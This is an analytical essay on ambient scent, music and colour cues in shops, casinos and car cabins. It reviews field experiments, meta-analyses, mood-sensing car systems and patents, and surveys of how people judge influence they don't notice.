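The company that supplied the scents had set them at a strength that about a quarter of customers would notice. But 27 of the 40 buyers in the scented shop said they had smelled something, though only six named anything close to the actual scent. Noticing a smell was unrelated to how much buyers spent. The sample is small, but the results don't support the idea that a scent has to go unnoticed to work.

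Sales figures don't show whether the linen smell misled customers. It came from a machine near the entrance, but second-hand clothes that smell of fresh linen seem clean. That impression was accurate if the shop had washed its stock; otherwise, the scent misled customers about something they cared about.

### Scent beside the slot machines

In 1995 Alan Hirsch, who worked for a smell and taste research foundation in Chicago, reported an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. He scented the air around some slot machines for a weekend and compared the amount gambled with the amounts from the weekends before and after. Limbic Signal's *Consumer Engineering* (2022), a blog post that quotes the paper, gives the average increase in money gambled as 45% with one scent. A second scent, which a panel had also found pleasant, had no effect.

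Gamblers could smell the scent that worked, though they may not have known it was there for an experiment. The comparison rests on one weekend, so a convention in town or a large jackpot nearby could have drawn more people to those machines. The blog also reports that the casino released less scent on Sunday, when people gambled less, and cites this as a sign that the amount of scent mattered. A simpler explanation is that people gambled less on Sunday because they had to work on Monday.

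Hancock (2009), in *The Efficacy of fragrance use for enhancing the slot machine gaming experience*, rotated four fragrances through five areas of a large American casino over 20 days and compared daily betting on 253 machines with the previous two and a half months. Fragrance in general increased betting, and so did two blends made largely from natural ingredients. Rotating the scents was better than testing over a single weekend, because a busy corner of the casino got more than one of them. But gamblers move between neighbouring machines, so the results from the 253 machines are far from independent.

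Extra spending is hardest to defend as a service in casinos. A customer who pays more for wine at least gets a different bottle, but slot machines keep a share of what people bet. If a machine keeps 8% on average, somebody who bets $1,000 can expect to lose $80. If scent raised her betting by 45%, she could expect to lose $116. Some gamblers might enjoy the extra time and others might have meant to stop, but we can't tell them apart using the betting figures from either experiment.

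### Better visits and unwanted purchases

Sales figures measure what the business gained, but whether the customer gained depends on whether she would endorse the extra purchase if she knew what had prompted it. In Tel Aviv, diners who heard slow music stayed 23 minutes longer than those who heard fast music and paid no more, which looks like a gain for them. Malcman and colleagues recommend fast music at busy times because it frees tables sooner. That would benefit the restaurant and people waiting for a table, but perhaps not diners who leave earlier than they had intended.

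Some ambient changes may help people do what they already want. In two field experiments and several laboratory studies of music volume, Biswas, Lund and Szocs (2019) found that quiet music increased sales of healthy food by relaxing people. A customer who is trying to eat better would probably approve. Milliman's slow music, by contrast, was associated with about three more drinks, and some diners would have been less pleased with that effect.

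Several researchers measured satisfaction, but only on the spot. Caldwell and Hibbert asked diners whether they had enjoyed the meal and would come back. Daunfeldt's team surveyed customers' emotions, and de Groot asked customers about their mood, the shop and its staff. The linen scent improved all of de Groot's ratings, but the improvement did not explain the higher spending. De Groot's customers filled in the questionnaire at the counter, next to the scent machine, so the scent could have influenced both the purchase and how customers judged it.

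De Groot also asked whether people had doubts about their purchases, the closest any of these experiments came to measuring regret. None appears to have asked customers again a week later.

Shops could learn more about whether customers regret their purchases without interviewing anybody. A clothing or cosmetics chain knows which items customers return, and a loyalty scheme shows whether a member who spent more this week spends less over the next few weeks. The Dutch chain could have compared refunds in the 70 shops that played slow music with refunds in the 70 that played fast music. Refund data would still leave out purchases that people regret but can't return, such as a third drink or another hour at the slot machines.

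## Pooled results: how large the effects in shops are

Individual shop experiments conflict so much that almost any choice of music has some support. Meta-analyses give a better idea of the typical effect. Garlin and Owen's *Setting the tone with the tune* (2006) pooled 32 studies of background music and found small to moderate effects. *Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2017) combined 66 studies of music, scent and colour, with 15,621 participants in 74 separate samples.

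Roschk and colleagues compared the presence of music or scent with its absence, and warm colours such as red with cool ones such as blue. They looked at arousal, pleasure, satisfaction with the visit, and "behavioural intentions", which include plans to buy or come back but also some actual spending.

### Turning correlations into shoppers

The results are correlations, where $r = 0$ means that the cue made no difference. If equal numbers of people were exposed and unexposed, $r$ converts to a standardised difference:

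$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}.$$

An $r$ of 0.22 is a $d$ of about 0.45, so the two groups' averages are a little under half a standard deviation apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random exposed shopper scores higher than a random unexposed one is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. A $d$ of 0.2 gives 56%, compared with 50% if the cue did nothing. The table converts the averages for music and scent in this way.

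| Outcome | Music, r (95% interval) | Chance of scoring higher with music | Scent, r (95% interval) | Chance of scoring higher with scent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.11) | 52% | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) | 54% |
| Pleasure | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | 56% | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) | 55% |
| Satisfaction | 0.23 (0.17 to 0.28) | 63% | 0.18 (0.10 to 0.27) | 60% |
| Intentions and spending | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.18) | 57% | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 53% |

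As a rule of thumb, a correlation (r) of 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Warm colours produced more arousal than cool ones (r = 0.16) but less satisfaction (r = −0.25), with no clear difference in pleasure or intentions.

Both music and scent affected satisfaction more than intentions. This gives some support to shopkeepers who describe music and scent as a service, although only five music experiments and four scent experiments measured satisfaction.

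Music had no clear effect on arousal, which is some evidence against the theory that it increases sales by stimulating shoppers. But when a study tested several styles of music, Roschk and colleagues averaged the results, so the effects of a fast song that excited shoppers and a slow one that relaxed them could cancel out. Music does seem to change arousal during exercise. *Effects of music on affective responses to acute exercise*, a meta-analysis, found standardised effects of about 0.4 on both valence and arousal.

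Squaring $r$ gives the share of variation that a cue accounts for. Scent accounts for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. The 22% that Chen and colleagues reported for scent in a car cabin isn't comparable, because their measure left out some of the variation.

### The same cue in different places

Even an accurate average can be a poor guide to the effect in a particular shop. Results for scent and intentions ranged from r = −0.15 to 0.46, and those for music and intentions from −0.06 to 0.40. For eight of the 12 combinations of cue and outcome, the studies differed by more than the chance variation expected from small experiments.

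A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that scent's true effect on intentions mostly lies between −0.1 and 0.2, depending on the setting. If so, between a fifth and a quarter of businesses would do slightly worse with a scent. For music, the same calculation gives about one in twenty.

The type of business may explain some of this. Scent's effect on intentions averaged 0.34 in services and 0.04 in shops, though only two of the experiments were in services. Roschk and colleagues suggest that customers rely more on their surroundings when there is no product to inspect. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analytic comparison of scent effect between retailing and hospitality*, pooled 102 effects from 55 articles and also found that scent affected thoughts and behaviour more in hospitality than in shops. Taxis are services too, which is a reason to take the reassuring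 taxi seriously, but liking a hotel is very different from judging whether a car is safe.

In samples with a higher proportion of women, scent had a larger effect on pleasure (0.18 against 0.07 in other samples) and music had almost no effect on intentions (0.01 against 0.17). Roschk and colleagues made dozens of comparisons like these, so a few would probably look significant by chance.

### Why the averages may be too high

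Publication bias could have inflated these averages. The experiments on scent and intentions averaged about 250 participants each, so a result needed an $r$ of about 0.12 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 and journals printed only significant increases, every printed result would be more than twice the true effect. The actual average was 0.05, so journals can't have been that strict, but a milder preference for significant increases would still have raised it.

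Roschk and colleagues tested whether missing null results could undermine their averages by using the "fail-safe N", the number of such results that would make an average non-significant. For music and intentions it was 314, well above the 105 that the usual rule requires. For scent and intentions it was 129, only just above the required 115. For scent and arousal it was 49, below the required 80.

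This check is weak because it assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average, when some may have found that the cue put customers off. It also tests only whether an effect would stop being significant, not how much smaller it would become, so none of the averages in the table is corrected for publication bias. The abstracts of the 2024 scent analysis and a 2024 analysis of shop design don't mention such a correction either.

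Repeating experiments would help expose inflated results, but researchers rarely do it. When McGrath and colleagues repeated the chocolate-scent experiment in 2016, they knew of only one other published replication of a study on ambient scent.

Roschk and colleagues adjusted for measurement error, which makes the averages larger. Careless or ambiguous answers to a questionnaire make a cue's effect look smaller, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. With a reliability of 0.81, for example, an observed 0.117 becomes 0.13. This adjustment is reasonable for feelings. But where a study used a single measure, the researchers applied the average reliability of the other studies. They probably did this for spending too, which a till records much more accurately than a questionnaire records pleasure, so the adjustment may overstate the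 effects on spending.

Roschk and colleagues found no significant difference between effects in real and imagined settings. Imagined shops could have inflated the averages, because someone looking at pictures in a quiet laboratory has no children or shopping list to distract her from the music. But the average effect of music on intentions was larger in real settings (0.17 against 0.08).

Student samples did not raise the averages either. The only significant difference was that music affected students' intentions less than other people's (0.07 against 0.17). The averages and intervals for non-students and for real places are identical, so they probably come from the same 10 experiments. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the people or the place made the difference. The groups were also so small that a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

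Other analyses did find that results depended on the studies' methods. The American Marketing Association's *JM Insights in the Classroom* (2020) summarises a larger scent analysis in which effects were bigger when the products or services were imaginary. Fong and colleagues found that results in hospitality varied with the type of participant, the research design and the setting.

Counting intentions alongside purchases is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know about sales, because a customer can tick "likely to return" without spending anything. *Beauty in the eyes of the beholder* (Oduro and De Nisco, 2024) combined 76 articles on shop and website design and found average effects of 0.32 on intentions and 0.22 on approach behaviour. Roschk and colleagues did not separate intentions from spending, so their 0.13 for music can't be read as an effect on sales.

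*The Influence of Instore Music on Sales* (2023), a review from GEMA, reports that only 25% of music studies up to 2006 examined financial returns, while 41% examined feelings. GEMA is a German music-rights society that earns money when shops play music.

Oduro and De Nisco's averages by cue were 0.22 for lighting, 0.23 for layout, 0.24 for colour and 0.28 for product display. Even at 0.22, an exposed shopper would score higher than an unexposed one about 63% of the time. These effects look larger than those of music and scent, but the colour figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier meta-analysis by Roschk and colleagues, which found no clear effect of colour on intentions. One possible reason is that Roschk and colleagues always subtracted scores for cool colours from scores for warm ones, so results in opposite directions cancelled out. An analysis that counted any improvement as positive,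 whichever colour produced it, would get a larger average.

### What 3% more spending means

Roschk and Hosseinpour (2019), in *Delivering an Optimal In-Store Shopping Experience with Scent*, combined 671 effects and found that pleasant scents improved customers' responses by 3% to 15% on average. They predicted that spending would rise by 3% in average conditions and 23% in the most favourable ones, but warned that scent could also reduce spending.

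The 23% figure applies only if a shop uses scent in an ideal manner, Roschk explains in Weingarden (2019), *Does Smell Sell?*, a press release on the analysis. The scent has to suit the shop and its products, be familiar to customers and not be a jarring blend. The researchers give the example of lavender in a French florist's. An ordinary shop with an ordinary scent can expect something closer to 3%, before any allowance for publication bias.

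Suppose, as an invented example, that shoppers spend $40 on average, with a standard deviation of $30. An extra 3% is $1.20, or a $d$ of 0.04. An experiment would need nearly 10,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and more if everyone in the shop on a given day smelled the same thing. Few experiments on music or scent have nearly that many customers.

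A chain with a million such visits a year would take an extra $1.2 million, so a shop can have a good reason to use a cue that barely affects the average customer. But the pooled average would be the same whether every customer spent $1.20 more or one in 30 spent $36 more. It is hard to argue that the shop has overridden anyone's judgement in the first case, but in the second, a few people may have bought something substantial that they otherwise wouldn't have.

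The pooled results also cannot show that the influence goes unnoticed. The University of Klagenfurt's *Proven effect*, a summary of the 2017 meta-analysis, states that customers are often unaware that they are exposed to these cues. That claim comes from earlier literature, and the meta-analysis did not compare people who noticed a cue with people who didn't. Roschk and Hosseinpour advise shops to make a scent noticeable but not overpowering.

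### What adaptation could add

The averages mostly describe cues that everyone in a place receives, whereas the selling shop's software tries to suit the music to its customers, which could raise sales more. In an invented example, half of shoppers spend 6% more when music plays and the other half spend 4% less. If both halves normally spend the same, playing music to everyone raises sales by 1%. Playing it only to the first half raises them by 3%, three times as much, with the same music.

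The software would have to know who belongs to which half. If it classifies each shopper correctly with probability $p$, the gain in percent is

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 6p - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4(1-p) = 5p - 2.$$

At 75% accuracy the gain is 1.75%. Below 60%, the shop would do better to stop guessing and play music to everyone.

The gain would shrink further because everyone in a shop hears the same music. Suppose the software knows each customer's type perfectly but can only turn the music on or off for the whole shop. With two randomly chosen customers present, the gain falls from 3% to 2%. With ten it is about 1.2%, and with 50 it is barely more than the 1% from leaving the music on all day. A taxi with one passenger would keep the full 3%. On these assumptions, reading customers' faces would add little in a busy shop but much more in a car or taxi.

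The variation between studies shows that cues work differently in different places, but it doesn't show whether two shoppers in the same shop respond in opposite ways. To find that out, researchers would have to observe the same customers on many visits, with and without the cue. People's different tastes in music give some reason to expect individual differences. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of music in tourism and hospitality settings*, Trompeta, Karantinou and colleagues (2022) pooled 209 effects from 56 studies and found that, in places people visit for pleasure, liking the music mattered more than its tempo, volume or fit with the setting.

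A fair test would compare an adaptive system with the best fixed playlist. Comparing it with silence would credit adaptation with the full 3% in the example, when adaptation added only two percentage points. The studies that come closest to a fair test did not compare adaptive systems with the best fixed playlist, though others may have.

In 1993 Yalch and Spangenberg divided an American clothing shop into zones and played music suited to the age and sex of each zone's expected customers. They matched the music to types of customer rather than to anyone's mood at the time. The Stockholm supermarket experiments suggest that a shop could adapt its music more simply, by day of the week. The University of Bath reports that music may even reduce spending at weekends, though the evidence for this is weak. If it does, a shop could gain by setting a timer to turn the music off on Friday.

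*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Music Biometrics Influencing Customers' Retail Buying Behavior*, by Rodgers, Yeung and colleagues, reports an experiment with 386 customers of an optician's shop in China. Over five weekdays, the shop played liked, disliked, slow and fast music on one day each and no music on the last. Everyone in the shop on a given day heard the same kind of music, so the experiment could not measure any gain from adapting music to individuals. Each condition ran for only one day, so the experiment also could not separate the effect of the music from that of the day. Despite the paper's title, the outcome was what customers said about their satisfaction and loyalty, not what they bought.

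Rodgers and colleagues describe a system that uses a webcam to capture customers' expressions and work out which music pleases them. They hid the biometric technology during the experiment because customers who knew about it might have behaved differently.

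## What carmakers and shops have built and announced

There is more to gain from adaptive systems in cars than in busy shops, and since at least 2019 carmakers have described cabins that detect moods. But drivers have to start the comfort features sold by Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi themselves. Cabins that act automatically on an estimate of the driver's feelings appear mostly as prototypes, research projects and patents.

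### Programmes that the driver starts

Mercedes-Benz's British sales page *ENERGIZING COMFORT* offers five programmes by monthly subscription: Refresh, Warmth, Vitality, Joy and Well-being. They combine features such as coloured light, seat massage and air conditioning. According to the owner's manual, Vitality is meant to counteract fading attention on monotonous drives with fast music, a massage and a pleasant fragrance.

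A feature called the Energizing Coach recommends a programme based on the traffic, the weather and the length of the trip. If the driver links a Garmin smartwatch and agrees to share its data, the coach also takes her physical state into account. According to a press text that Conceptcarz reposted, an algorithm estimates her stress from the watch's readings, and the cabin changes once she accepts the recommendation.

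Asking the driver first limits the damage when the car misjudges her mood. Heart rate mainly reflects arousal, so a driver singing along to a favourite song may have much the same heart rate as a furious one. She can ignore a suggestion to relax, but a fully automatic cabin might replace her song. However, the suggestion takes some of her attention while she is driving.

Research on tired drivers only partly supports the Vitality programme. In the Chinese motorway study, fast music held off fatigue but also impaired attention. The sales page says the programmes can improve drivers' fitness and well-being, but cites no trial.

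BMW's version, the Caring Car, has two three-minute programmes, Vitalize and Relax, according to BMWBlog. The driver picks one from a menu or starts one by telling the voice assistant how she feels, so the car doesn't need to estimate her mood. If she says she is tired, the lights turn green and the temperature on her side drops to 18°C. Autoblog (2022) found both programmes in a BMW 330e. According to that car's menu, Vitalize uses climate control, light and music to invigorate the driver.

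A driver who has read that menu knows what the cue is, what it does and who it is for. Three minutes may not be enough for a long drive, since the effects in the parked Lincoln faded once the cues stopped.

Audi introduced a similar product in India in February 2026. *Audi India Launches My Auras Multi-Sensory In-Car Experience Platform* (Ohri, 2026) describes preset combinations of music, light, climate and seat settings that drivers activate through an app or the car's screen.

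In a release for the new CLA, which went on sale in 2025, Mercedes-Benz says the car's voice assistant recognises emotions during a conversation and can respond to them. *New Mercedes-Benz CLA can recognize your emotions and react to them*, an article on the popular car site Supercar Blondie, adds that the assistant judges emotion from the driver's voice and that its on-screen figure changes colour, for example to green if the driver seems happy.

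That is very different from changing the cabin to alter her mood. It is also unclear how prominent the feature will remain. Mercedes-Benz's *The new MBUX generation and the MBUX Virtual Assistant* (2026), a factsheet issued with the electric C-Class, doesn't mention emotion recognition, and it describes the figure's colour as following the visual style the user has selected. Mercedes-Benz may have dropped the feature from newer cars or left it out of the factsheet.

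*Hyundai develops indoor car lighting tuned to the driver's mood* (Rawat, 2024) describes lighting from the parts maker Hyundai Mobis that monitors the driver's heart rate and stress and adjusts its colour and brightness. Rawat says it is in the IONIQ 6, an electric car already on sale. If that is right, the lighting is much closer to the calming car than anything from Mercedes-Benz or BMW. But the report comes from the same popular site, and suppliers often announce systems before any carmaker installs them, so the claim needs to be checked against Hyundai's own specifications.

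### Cabins that act without being asked

In July 2019 Jaguar Land Rover (2019) announced research on a system much like the calming car. A camera and other sensors would monitor the driver's mood, and the car would adjust the heating, ventilation, music and light to reduce stress. It might switch to calming colours for a stressed driver or play a favourite playlist for a tired one. Over time it would learn the driver's preferences.

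The company was also testing a headrest camera to monitor passengers in the back. If one of them looked tired, the car could dim the lights, tint the windows and raise the temperature to help them sleep. This might be welcome on a night drive, but a passenger trying to stay awake would have to notice what the car was doing and object. The related product on sale at the time was a monitor that warned drowsy drivers to take a break.

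Kia's 2019 prototypes at CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas, included a one-person cockpit that analysed the driver's emotional state and chose sounds and fragrances to suit it, according to Verdict. Automotive Interiors World describes a project by the supplier Antolin to infer occupants' emotional state and change the light, sound or smell automatically. In September 2025 the Chinese carmaker AVATR unveiled what iChongqing called the first "Emotion Intelligence" concept car. A company can present a concept car without deciding to sell it.

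By January 2026, suppliers at CES were presenting mood sensing as a component that any carmaker could buy. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *At CES, auto and tech companies transform cars into proactive companions* (2026) describes a mock six-seater van in which the supplier Gentex demonstrated cameras and sensors that monitor everyone inside. Gentex's Brian Brackenbury told visitors that the company could work out how to detect whether people were drowsy, eating, on the phone or angry, and that carmakers would decide how the car reacted.

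This division of work makes the product harder to judge, because the same anger detector could trigger a warning, a slow song or an advertisement, and Gentex would not choose which. Brackenbury also said that the data stay in the car and that the system deletes video frames after processing them. Both measures help protect privacy, but they don't prevent a car from using the images to change a driver's mood before deleting them.

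Some of the other presentations at the show were too vague to assess. Nvidia described a car that recognises a girl on her birthday and plays her favourite song, which requires knowing who she is but not how she feels. Computer Weekly's *CES 2026 Sony Honda Mobility drives out Afeela SDV prototype* (2026) reports that Sony Honda Mobility showed a pre-production Afeela and promoted it as a car that senses the driver. The slogan does not specify a sensor, a cue or a target.

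Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have a more specific design. Du, Li and Jia (2026), in *给汽车装上“情绪雷达” 中国团队打造新一代AI座舱*, visited the laboratory in June and saw students in a simulated drive while equipment recorded their brain activity, skin conductance and heart-rate variability. China Youth Net's *未来的AI座舱能治“路怒”？* (2026) explains what the cabin does with such estimates:

- If the driver is relaxed, it suggests music or films.
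- If a traffic jam or a car cutting in has upset her, it uses its voice and coloured light to soothe her.
- If she is very agitated or close to road rage, it interacts with her less, so as not to make things worse.

The last rule is the most interesting, because an obvious design would do more as the driver got angrier. The rule fits the warning in Braun and colleagues' review that trying to change a driver's mood can provoke resistance. It also suggests that a soothing cabin may help the angriest drivers least, although the safety argument is strongest for them. The news reports include no results that would test this. The researchers have run some early trials outside the laboratory, but widespread use on the road is still some way off.

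One of the Tsinghua researchers told Du and colleagues that future cabins might adjust the air conditioning, play a driver's favourite music and order her a coffee on the way to work. A driver might well want that, but once a cabin can both detect her mood and place orders, somebody has to decide whether it offers coffee because she is tired or because a café pays for the sale.

### What exists on paper

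A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but the owner doesn't have to build it. A patent application is only a request for that right. Examiners look mainly at whether an invention is new and properly described, and do not require a trial on drivers. In *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems*, Doerfler and Stark treat patents partly as a formal kind of speculative fiction, in which companies describe the future they would like. Patents are therefore reasonable evidence of what a company has thought about and wants to protect, but poor evidence of what its cars do.

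The most complete closed loop is in a patent granted in December 2018 to LP-Research, a company in Tokyo. *Machine learning for olfactory mood alteration* (Lin, Petersen and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that recognises the occupant, photographs her face, estimates her mood and releases a scent to change it. The car then photographs her again and learns from the result. The examples include calming an angry or excited person and making a distracted one alert.

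The last example shows why it matters who picks the target mood. Excitement can be pleasant, and a driver on her way to a wedding might not want the car to calm her down. None of the patent's 20 claims, which legally define the invention, includes a step in which the driver agrees to the scent. A carmaker could add one, but the loop works without it.

The loop also has a weakness in how it checks its own success. Lin and colleagues suggest that the software could use the expected effect of a scent to help it recognise the driver's mood afterwards. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software expects lavender to leave an angry driver calm four times out of five. It releases lavender, and the next photograph shows an expression that is twice as common among angry drivers as among calm ones. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine an expectation with new evidence, gives

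$$\frac{P(\text{calm})}{P(\text{angry})} = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{1}{2} = 2.$$

The software would put the chance that she is calm at 67%, although her face suggested anger. If it then recorded the lavender as a success, it would start next time from an even higher estimate that lavender calms her. Heart-rate and driving data, which the patent also covers, could expose the mistake, unless the same estimate skewed how the software interpreted them.

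General Motors has applied for a patent on a broader system. According to *What If Your Car Could Feel Your Mood?*, a summary by the patent-services firm GreyB, the system would use cameras, microphones and body sensors to classify the occupant's emotional state as positive or negative. It would then adjust light, music, temperature, massage or scent to match or improve that state. GreyB imagines a driver whose cabin soothes her without her touching a button, but also reports that the system asks for approval before making changes. GreyB does not say whether she would approve each change or consent to all of them in advance.

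Sony filed a patent application in July 2026 for a system that uses scent to advertise to people in cars. *Sony Patents Tech That Would Let You Smell Advertisements As You Drive* (Anderson, 2026) describes cameras that spot a billboard and a system that releases a matching scent into the cabin, such as chocolate for a Mars bar advertisement. The scent could grow stronger as the car approached the sign. Advertisers would register their signs on a server and could limit the scent to certain times of day. Cameras inside the car could estimate passengers' age and gender so that the system could aim the scent at particular people.

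As Anderson describes it, this system does not estimate anyone's mood, but it is close to the imaginary case of a coffee chain paying a carmaker to make drivers feel like stopping. An adult who sees the billboard may guess where the smell came from, while a child in the back may only feel hungry.

The table compares the main systems.

| System | Stage | What it senses | What it changes | Target | Who starts it |
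|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz Energizing Comfort | On sale | Trip data, and watch data if linked | Light, music, scent, air, massage | Depends on the programme | Driver |
| BMW Caring Car | On sale | The driver's request | Light, music, air | Energy or relaxation | Driver |
| Mercedes-Benz CLA assistant | On sale | Emotion during conversation | Its responses | Responses that suit the driver's mood | Driver, by talking to it |
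| Jaguar Land Rover | Research, 2019 | Face and bodily signals | Light, media, air | Less stress, or sleep in the back | Car |
| Gentex | Demonstration, 2026 | Anger, drowsiness and behaviour | Carmaker decides | Carmaker decides | Carmaker decides |
| Tsinghua University | Laboratory, 2026 | Brain, skin and heart signals | Voice, light, how often it interacts | Calm | Car |
| LP-Research | Patent, 2018 | Face, with optional heart and driving data | Scent | A safer mood | Car |
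| General Motors | Application, published 2025 | Face, voice and bodily signals | Light, music, air, massage, scent | Match or improve mood | Car, after asking |
| Sony | Application, 2026 | Billboards, passengers' age and gender | Scent | Interest in a product | Advertisers set the conditions |

### Shops

Carmakers advertise comfort features to the people who will use them, but shops have little reason to tell customers that the music is meant to make them spend more. Public announcements are therefore a worse guide to what shops do than to what cars do.

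The published trials support claims about playlists better than claims about software that adapts. Soundtrack Your Brand can cite the trial in Stockholm restaurants, but those playlists did not respond to live sales or customers' faces. The researchers in the Chinese optician's shop did not adapt the music to individuals either. Neither experiment would support a company's claim that its cameras increased sales.

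### How companies justify reading emotions

Doerfler and Stark examined how two suppliers, Cerence and Affectiva, explain why a car should track its driver's emotions. Their sources included 11 patents, 10 technical papers, investor documents and advertising. Cerence's voice assistants are in more than 450 million cars. Affectiva grew out of research at the MIT Media Lab and now belongs to Smart Eye, a Swedish eye-tracking company.

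Safety was the most common justification. Smart Eye, for example, states that traffic kills somebody every 24 seconds, but this doesn't show that reading faces makes driving safer. Doerfler and Stark point out that many of the companies' examples involve drowsiness and distraction, which have little to do with emotion. A camera that wakes a sleeping driver may save her life, but this is no reason to think that detecting irritation and changing the lights would save lives too.

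The companies also treated the size of their datasets as a sign of accuracy. Smart Eye cites 12 million videos of faces from more than 90 countries. More data can help software recognise a frown in poor light, but it can't help the software tell whether a frowning driver is angry or concentrating if the people who labelled the videos couldn't tell. According to Doerfler and Stark, the companies assume that emotions have universal, readable expressions, a theory that many psychologists dispute.

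The second main justification was personalisation, which can conflict with the first. Cerence promotes karaoke and guided tours for the car, neither of which obviously helps a driver concentrate. Companies cited personalisation more in advertising than in patents, which suggests that they adjust the argument to the audience. They also promised business customers productivity. Cerence sells fleet owners a system that automates drivers' safety reports and records of their hours. If such a system also tracked emotions, it would monitor the drivers, while the customer would be the fleet owner.

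Doerfler and Stark complain that the companies never suggest driving less. One of Cerence's ideas for a sleepy driver, for example, is to tell her jokes. But Jaguar Land Rover's drowsiness monitor recommends a break, so the criticism doesn't apply to the whole industry. Their point about routes is stronger, since a car that soothes its driver by sending her down quieter streets may only move the traffic and stress to other people.

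The study is a close reading of how companies argue, so it cannot show whether their products work. Doerfler and Stark also chose which types of justification to look for before they started, and one of them did most of the classification. Their account of the safety argument is still convincing, because the companies' own examples show how easily they can use evidence about sleepiness to support claims about mood.

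### What drivers know about the sensors

Owners can control a mood-sensing feature only if they know what is sensing them. For *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*, Li, Yu and Yang interviewed 18 regular car users for an average of 100 minutes each. Most did not know where the microphones in their cars were or how many there were. Many knew they could switch some sensors off in the settings but hesitated because they were unsure what else would stop working.

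One driver recalled a passenger who saw the cabin camera and asked if he was being monitored. The driver reassured him without knowing the answer. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on the owner to tell passengers about the system. As a precaution, one person bought a cover for the camera, and four had worn face masks in ride-hailing cars with cameras.

Participants worried more about cameras and microphones than about physiological signals, perhaps because it is easier to imagine someone misusing a photograph than a pulse reading, although the pulse may be more useful for estimating stress. They were aged 22 to 34, and the researchers had explained the sensors and their privacy risks before discussing the scenarios, so other drivers may know less and worry less.

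Openness also has a drawback. One driver interviewed disliked fatigue alerts because everyone in the car heard them and felt entitled to judge. An announcement that the driver seems angry could be worse, particularly if a passenger caused the anger. A private message after the journey would inform the driver without telling everyone else.

### Evidence of harm

Companies would not report an injury in a patent or announcement, so these documents can't show that the systems are harmless. Crash investigators might also miss a link between a crash and these systems, since they would have to know that the car had changed its music or light shortly before the collision. Carmakers could look for such a link if they logged each adjustment.

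Drivers in the MIT simulator crashed more often with the obvious breathing guide. Doerfler and Stark warn that emotion recognition works less well on people with darker skin, and that police could use its data as a pretext for biased stops. These are plausible risks rather than recorded cases of harm from a product.

Anderson reports that Jeep caused controversy by sending advertisements to the screens in customers' cars, and that BMW drew criticism for promoting a Spider-Man film in its cars. Owners could object because they saw the advertisements. If the companies had used a scent or a song instead, fewer people might have complained, even if it had influenced them more.

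## What people accept, and whether telling them weakens the effect

People can't complain about cues they don't notice, so researchers have to ask them what they would accept. Most of these surveys are about advertising or government policy, not cabins and shops that detect moods, but they give some idea of how people judge influence they don't notice.

### Where people suspect hidden influence

For *Overstepping the boundaries of free choice*, the psychologist Magda Osman asked 399 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for everyday examples of psychology being used to influence them unconsciously. About 45% of the examples came from marketing and advertising, 19% from research and 7% from political campaigns (Osman, 2023, in *Free will*). People typically described methods that subtly change moods and thoughts, such as a shop piping the smell of fresh bread outside to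 draw customers in.

Osman and Christos Bechlivanidis later collected personal experiences from 961 people in 27 countries for *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs*. Marketing again made up 45% of these experiences. People believed they had kept some free choice in every setting.

These surveys can only count influences that people noticed or suspected. Marketing may top the list because people know that advertisers try to influence them, not because hidden influence is most common there.

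In eight further studies, Osman gave 1,230 people scenarios based on the earlier examples. They rated how much unconscious manipulation each involved and how much free choice remained. Osman expected people who saw more manipulation to see less free choice, but in most of the studies the two ratings were not reliably linked. One possible reason is that people think such methods work better on others than on themselves. Another is that they don't mind being steered when little is at stake, as with a cheap brand of toothpaste. When people vividly imagined being manipulated, they saw it as a greater threat to their free choice.

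The answers also depend on whose experience people have in mind. *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* covers three studies with 882 people. Participants who considered the question in general rated research and therapy as the most likely settings for hidden manipulation, while those who considered their own lives chose media and marketing.

A customer could agree that a shop manipulates people with music and still be sure that she chose her jumper freely. If she approves of the music because she thinks it affects only other customers, she has not really agreed to let it affect her.

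People's feeling that they chose freely is also weak evidence that nothing influenced them. In experiments with a magician's trick, 52% of people picked the easiest card to reach from a row of four, about twice the share expected by chance. They felt just as free as people who picked another card. The supermarket customers who bought French wine while French music played were unaware of what had influenced them.

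### Subliminal messages in cinemas

Reisch and Sunstein (2016), in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, asked people in six countries whether they approved of 15 possible government policies. Most were nudges, such as calorie labels, but one would have required cinemas to show subliminal advertisements against smoking and overeating, too brief for people to be aware of them. Another would have required cinemas to openly show messages with the same aims. Comparing approval of the two gives a rough idea of how much people mind the secrecy.

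| Country | Approve of open messages | Approve of subliminal messages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 77% | 54% | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 49% | 18 |
| France | 66% | 40% | 26 |
| Germany | 63% | 42% | 21 |
| Hungary | 40% | 37% | 3 |
| Denmark | 35% | 25% | 10 |

Secrecy clearly reduced support. With each country weighted equally, average approval fell from 58% for the open messages to 41% for the hidden ones. But about two in five people approved of the hidden messages, which Reisch and Sunstein call unambiguously manipulative. In Hungary, most people rejected the open messages too, so secrecy can't have been their main objection. The wording may also explain part of the gap, because the open messages were called "public education messages" and the hidden ones "advertisements".

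People were even less keen on a policy under which tax returns would assume that everybody wanted to give €50 to the Red Cross unless they said otherwise. In five of the six countries this was less popular than the subliminal messages, and in Hungary the two were equally popular. In Britain, for example, 25% approved of the donation and 49% of the subliminal messages. Reisch and Sunstein conclude that people don't want the government to take their money without their explicit consent, even for a good cause.

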